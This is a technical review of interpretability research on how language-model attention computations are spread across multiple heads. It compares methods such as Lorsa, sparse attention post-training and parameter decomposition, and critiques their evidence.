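By this measure, half of the units use several heads. The 25% figure would match either the units that need exactly two heads or those that need three or more. The count also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 89% from one head would count as spread over two.

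Someone who studies individual heads can still find a unit that is spread across several of them. The "you" unit draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and both perform induction. Under the merging rule, two heads with similar patterns can supply parts of the same operation even if the layer has plenty of heads for all its operations.

Another experiment roughly estimates how much the units gain from new patterns. When the researchers fixed all of Lorsa's QK matrices to those of the original heads, each unit could use the pattern of only one original head. The layer then left 12.4% of the variation in the output unexplained, compared with 11.2% when the matrices started the same but could change. Lorsa therefore learns something that the original patterns lack, but the difference in error is small. We can't compare this directly with the transcoder result, which measures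 extra features at equal error, but it suggests that the apparent need for several heads depends on the method.

### How the method affects the result

Lorsa's QK matrices need many dimensions. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers made them narrower than those of the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem rebuilding attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. The training may have caused this failure, but some attention features may also not be simple in this sense. If they aren't, a method that allows only simple units will split a single operation into pieces.

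More than half of Lorsa's units never became active, partly because of how they were initialized. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a version that divides the units into one group per original head and initializes each group in the directions its head uses. With the same training settings, far fewer units were inactive and the reconstruction improved. Because each group starts from one head, the change could also affect how many units end up spread over several heads.

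Other methods restrict each learned feature to a single head. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and gives every head its own encoder to prevent "cross-head entanglement". This restriction applies even if the original model spreads a feature across heads. Kissane and colleagues allowed features to span several heads in GPT-2, so we can't compare how much features spread in the two studies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its outputs, and also finds that most of the pieces in attention layers span several heads.

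Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the original heads. They found that errors build up from layer to layer with multi-token transcoders or autoencoders on attention outputs, until the unexplained part dominates. They therefore use autoencoders on the residual stream and measure how much each head contributes to the connection between two features. For a feature with direction v_s at token j and another with direction v_t at token i in the next layer, the contribution of head h is

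```
a_s a_t · A_h[i,j] · (v_s OV_h v_t^T)
```

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations. The connection's attention part is the sum of these terms over the heads, so the additive form lets several heads carry one connection.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally". To prevent this, Kamath and colleagues had to remove information about the names of aunts and uncles from the keys of about 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many for the same effect. The larger number apparently includes heads that matter only because later heads compensate when earlier ones fail.

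In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attention features are spread over several heads, but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are studied together. A group of heads that can each be understood alone doesn't qualify, even if the group does something complex. The "you" unit and the two induction heads in GPT-2 don't meet this standard. Luger and colleagues suggest trying existing methods on a few early heads that are already understood, so that researchers can judge the results.

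The methods are still developing. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now combines Lorsa with similar replacements for the feed-forward layers in Qwen3-1.7B, a newer open model. For each Lorsa unit, it lists the pairs of features that make the unit attend from one token to another. This provides information that multi-token transcoders lack, although each unit still has a QK matrix with many dimensions.

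### Training a model to use fewer heads

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself so that it becomes easier to interpret. They continue training an existing model with a gate on every connection between two tokens in every head. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key:

```
gate[i,j]  =  1 with probability sigmoid(q_i · k_j), otherwise 0
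weight     =  gate[i,j] × softmax weight
```

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a chosen target. A closed gate sets an attention weight to exactly zero, and the remaining weights don't have to sum to 1. A head can therefore close all its gates when it isn't needed, instead of putting its weight on the first token. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token almost disappeared in layer 5 and later layers.

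The researchers trained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, on texts of 512. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, or fewer than ten per head in a full text, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and it performed almost as well as before on a range of standard tests.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the heads behind particular behaviours. They ranked the heads by the effect of changing each one alone, then added them in that order until the set accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across tasks and models, the original versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections.

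The ranking may exaggerate how many heads the original model needs, because heads that compensate for each other can both appear far down the list. This ranking required 61 heads, but a smaller set might have worked.

The sparse model relies on partly different heads and mostly different connections from the original, so it isn't simply the original with its unnecessary parts removed. On two tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. For individual connections, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse model shows that GPT-2 can copy text with far fewer heads at almost the same overall loss, but not how the original model divided the work.

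Even the sparse GPT-2 uses several heads for what looks like a single step. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" raise the score of "small". Accounting for 80% of this effect took more than 40 heads in the original model and five in the sparse model. Those five heads all read from the same earlier token and wrote to the last one in parallel.

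## Previous-token attention spread across a layer's heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire and elsewhere, splits an attention layer's own weights into parts, whereas transcoders and replacement layers learn new parts that imitate the layer. The method works on the stacked query, key, value and output matrices that programs use for speed, without first dividing them into heads, so a part can lie in one head or extend over several.

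### Splitting the weights into subcomponents

The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and a small remainder, which together add up exactly to the original matrix. Each subcomponent reads one direction from its input and writes one direction in proportion to what it reads.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues want a split in which each token needs only a few subcomponents, and removing the others at that token doesn't change the model's predictions. They train a second network that gives every subcomponent an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. The model then runs with each subcomponent multiplied by

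```
m  =  g + (1 - g) r          r anywhere between 0 and 1
```

The subcomponent stays in full if g is 1, but if g is 0 it can be kept, weakened or removed, depending on r. Training penalises high importance, and adds a further penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens. This makes the method more likely to separate unrelated jobs that happen to fit into a single rank-one matrix.

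Training also penalises changes in the model's predictions, both for random values of r and for values an adversary chooses to do the most damage. The method's predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used only random values and was demonstrated mainly on toy models.

The adversary matters because the effects of subcomponents can cancel. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would not detect that either one affects it. An adversary can remove only the second, which raises the score by 5.

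A similar problem came up when Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents, found without an adversary, the probability rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to restore. With a set of 150 subcomponents found with an adversary, the probability fell only to 0.443. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out much of the computation that determines whether the model predicts it or another word.

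### The decomposed model

The model has four layers, each with six heads of width 128, and a residual stream of width 768. Of its 67 million parameters, 28 million are outside the embeddings, in 24 matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed these matrices into up to 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. An average token needs 205 of them.

The table shows the prediction loss with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of the original model's training after which it had reached the same loss:

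```

loss     share of training
original model                           2.71          100%
all subcomponents, no remainder          2.72           82%
random values of r                       2.84           27%
only subcomponents with g above 0        2.94           12%
```

The subcomponents marked as important therefore form a noticeably worse model. The adversary can also still break the decomposition if it searches long enough. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which would be zero if the predictions were identical, is 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. In these tests the adversary must use the same r for a given subcomponent across a whole batch of texts, so it can't rely on chance features of one text.

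Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an unrestricted adversary could combine many tiny, harmless errors into a large one. But they think much more robustness than this is achievable.

### From subcomponents to attention scores

Take a query subcomponent c that reads the direction r_c and writes the row u_c, which has 768 numbers. The first 128 belong to the first head, the next 128 to the second, and so on. Write u_c^h for the part that belongs to head h. A key subcomponent k similarly reads s_k and writes w_k^h in head h. Leaving out the remainders, the matrices of one head are

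```
W_Q^h  =  sum over c of  r_c u_c^h           768 × 128
W_K^h  =  sum over k of  s_k w_k^h           768 × 128
```

Multiplying them gives the head's QK matrix as a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

```
QK_h  =  W_Q^h (W_K^h)^T
      =  sum over c, k of  r_c (u_c^h · w_k^h) s_k^T
```

The score that token i gives token j, before the division by √128, is then

```
S_h[i,j]  =  sum over c, k of  (x_i · r_c) (u_c^h · w_k^h) (x_j · s_k)
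```

The first factor measures how strongly the query subcomponent responds to token i, and the last measures how strongly the key subcomponent responds to token j. Only the middle factor varies between heads, so one pair of subcomponents can raise a token's score in one head and lower it in another. For example, suppose two heads each have width 1. If the query entries are 2 and 1 and the key entries are 1.5 and −1, the pair's strength is 2 × 1.5 = 3 in the first head and 1 × (−1) = −1 in the second.

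This model uses rotary position encoding, so the middle factor becomes u_c^h R_(i−j) (w_k^h)^T and depends on the distance between the tokens. That is enough to produce a preference for recent tokens whatever the words are. Suppose a head has three pairs of coordinates, which rotate by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 radians per token, and the query and key line up at a distance of one token. The strength is a sum of three cosines:

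```
distance in tokens       1        2        3        4
strength               3.00     2.39     1.00    -0.19
```

If both subcomponents respond at every token with about the same strength, their pair adds this curve to the scores everywhere in the text.

### Comparing strengths between heads

All heads share the two responses, but each head applies its own softmax, so equal strengths can have very different effects. Suppose a pair adds 2 to the previous token's score in two heads, each attending over ten tokens. If the other nine tokens score 0 in the first head, the previous token gets 45% of the weight. If another pair gives one of those nine a score of 5 in the second head and the other eight score 0, the previous token gets only 4.5%.

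To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues standardise the strengths within each head by subtracting the mean over all pairs and distances and dividing by the standard deviation. They also have to choose a sign for each subcomponent, because negating both of its vectors leaves its matrix unchanged but reverses the sign of its response. They use the sign of its average response on tokens where it is important.

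They justify the standardisation by saying that separate softmaxes make differences in scale between heads irrelevant. This isn't quite right, since doubling all of a head's scores sharpens its attention pattern. A standardised strength measures how a pair ranks among the other pairs in its head, but not how much attention the pair controls.

### One pair in several heads

The analysis focuses on layer 1, the second of the four layers (numbering starts at zero). Training left 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use there, which makes 720 pairs. Head 1 of this layer looks like a typical previous-token head. It puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and it favors that token more than any other head in the layer does, on both random and ordinary text. Several other heads also attend to the previous token, though less strongly.

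The largest query subcomponent, number 316, is important at 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent, number 329, is important at 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their standardised strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues then removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other made no distinguishable difference. In a second test, they subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the attention scores on individual texts. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in all heads where it had been moderate or strong.

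The second test is more specific, because removing subcomponent 316 also removes its pairs with other key subcomponents. Removing a random rank-one matrix of the same size as subcomponent 316 would be a better control than removing other query subcomponents. Most of those are smaller and matter on only a fraction of tokens, so removing one could hardly change an average over all tokens. Still, the two tests together make a good case that this pair produces most of the layer's recent-token attention.

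### What the heads copy

If several heads attend to the previous token, they could be copying the same information from it or different information. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV matrices read and write. For each head they formed two matrices:

```
read     OV_h OV_h^T
write    OV_h^T OV_h
```

They then took the cosine similarity between the matrices of different heads, treating each matrix as one long vector. The similarity is 1 if two heads read the same directions in the same proportions and 0 if all their directions are at right angles. Two random heads of this size have a similarity of about 0.143, roughly the same as two heads that share 18 of their 128 directions, if all directions count equally. They also gave more weight to directions in which the model's vectors vary more, and simulated the random baseline with the same weighting.

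Bushnaq and colleagues left out head 4, which seems to take little part in previous-token attention. Among the other five, the heads' similarity in what they read was close to the random baseline or slightly below it, and their similarity in what they write was close to the baseline or slightly above it. What head 1 reads overlapped with what heads 0 and 2 read about as much as chance would predict, and less with what the other two read. They call these effects very weak and suggest that the heads mostly carry different information forward, perhaps because a single head can't read enough of the previous token's vector.

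The paper's heading for this analysis is "non-overlapping subspaces", which is stronger than the measurements support. A similarity at the random baseline means that the heads overlap about as much as unrelated heads would. It does suggest that the heads aren't mainly copies, so they are probably not just backups for one another.

Under the merging rule, five heads with identical attention patterns would form one head of width 640. These heads have a similar bias towards recent tokens and read mostly different information, so together they act somewhat like a wide previous-token head. But their patterns differ too much to merge them exactly. If a second head put 30% of its attention on the previous token, giving it head 1's pattern would move at least 30% of its total attention.

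### A second job in head 1

About 40% of head 1's attention goes elsewhere. Part of it comes from query subcomponent 316 again, this time paired with key subcomponent 119. That one responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and to some common words such as "the" and "and". It is important at 16% of tokens. The pair is strongest at longer distances, and almost every head uses it in some form:

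```
head 0, head 5    boundaries a few tokens back
head 1            a boundary token's attention to itself
head 2            very recent boundaries, weakly
head 3            a smaller set of boundaries, mostly nearby
head 4            boundaries many tokens back
```

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this information helps the model close brackets and keep track of lists and quotations, though they did not trace how later layers use it. The heads again read from fairly different directions, but here the directions they write to are somewhat more similar than those of random heads.

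Calling head 1 a "previous-token head" would leave out this second behaviour, and studying head 1 alone would miss most of the range over which the layer attends to boundaries. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents both behaviours as cases in which a pair of query and key subcomponents is distributed across heads. Its claim that no other method could automatically identify attention computations that span heads is too strong, since multi-token transcoders and Lorsa can both learn features that draw on several heads. The pairs do improve on transcoders, because they also explain where the heads attend.

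### Shared weights and shared operations

A subcomponent of a stacked matrix can span heads because its row of 768 numbers includes a part for each head. Even a random row would have nonzero weights in all six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call nonzero weights in several heads only weak evidence of a distributed computation, and rely more on the ablations.

But the ablations leave open whether the heads perform one operation together or each perform their own version of it. Suppose all six heads had learned separately to prefer recent tokens, and all of them read the same direction r to do so. Their parts of the query matrix would be r u^0, r u^1 and so on. Placed side by side, these are

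```
[r u^0   r u^1   ...   r u^5]  =  r [u^0  u^1  ...  u^5]
```

which is a single rank-one matrix. The method would normally keep it whole, because splitting it by head would give the same output but use six important subcomponents per token instead of one. Removing it would then weaken recent-token attention in all six heads at once, as in the experiment.

A preference based purely on distance can also use any signal present at every token, so it wouldn't be surprising if several heads used the same one. The result shows that the heads' positional preferences depend on common directions in the stream, but not that later layers use the heads' outputs as one unit.

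Query subcomponent 308, by contrast, has its largest weights in head 3, smaller ones in head 5 and negligible ones in the other four. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with key subcomponents that respond to "it" and "there", so a head can attend from "is" back to "there" in "there is". The method could have spread this subcomponent across all six heads too, so the much wider spread of the previous-token pair probably reflects something about the model.

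The previous-token result doesn't meet the standard that Luger and colleagues set for attention features spread over several heads, because head 1's preference for the previous token is easy to see from that head alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also doesn't present the result as attention superposition, which would require more computations than heads.

### Objections and replications

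A reader commenting on the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected that the method seems to depend on each subcomponent mattering at only a few tokens, while the most important circuits may be active at many. A co-author replied that the method found the previous-token pair even though it is important at nearly every token, but conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were active at every token.

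This concession matters for subcomponents 316 and 329. If layer 1 performed two functions at every token using the same query direction, the method would be unlikely to separate them. Subcomponent 316 already takes part in two behaviours, and the method can separate these only because the key subcomponent for boundaries is active much less often.

Requiring the subcomponents to add up to the original weights is another restriction. Suppose a matrix multiplies every vector in a plane by 5, and the plane holds three features, 120 degrees apart. A natural description would have one rank-one part for each feature, which multiplies that feature by 5. But those three parts add up to a matrix that multiplies every vector in the plane by 7.5. If they were scaled down to give the correct sum, each would multiply its feature by less than 5. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than a matrix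 has dimensions, to find overlapping features, but a case like this has no exact split into three independently removable parts.

The decomposition also varies between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. Ordinary transcoders trained on one layer at a time reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and consider faithfulness to its computation more important than agreement between runs. A large subcomponent that is active almost everywhere may well be more stable than average, but the attention analysis comes from one decomposition of one model.

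Nobody seems to have independently replicated that analysis. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned selected subcomponents from the same decomposition of the same model, and got better results after switching to just the one whose description mentioned only German. This is some evidence that individual subcomponents correspond to real structure in the model, but it doesn't test whether attention behaviours span heads. The model is also about half the size of GPT-2 small and has a third as many layers, so it remains unclear how often larger models spread attention in this way.
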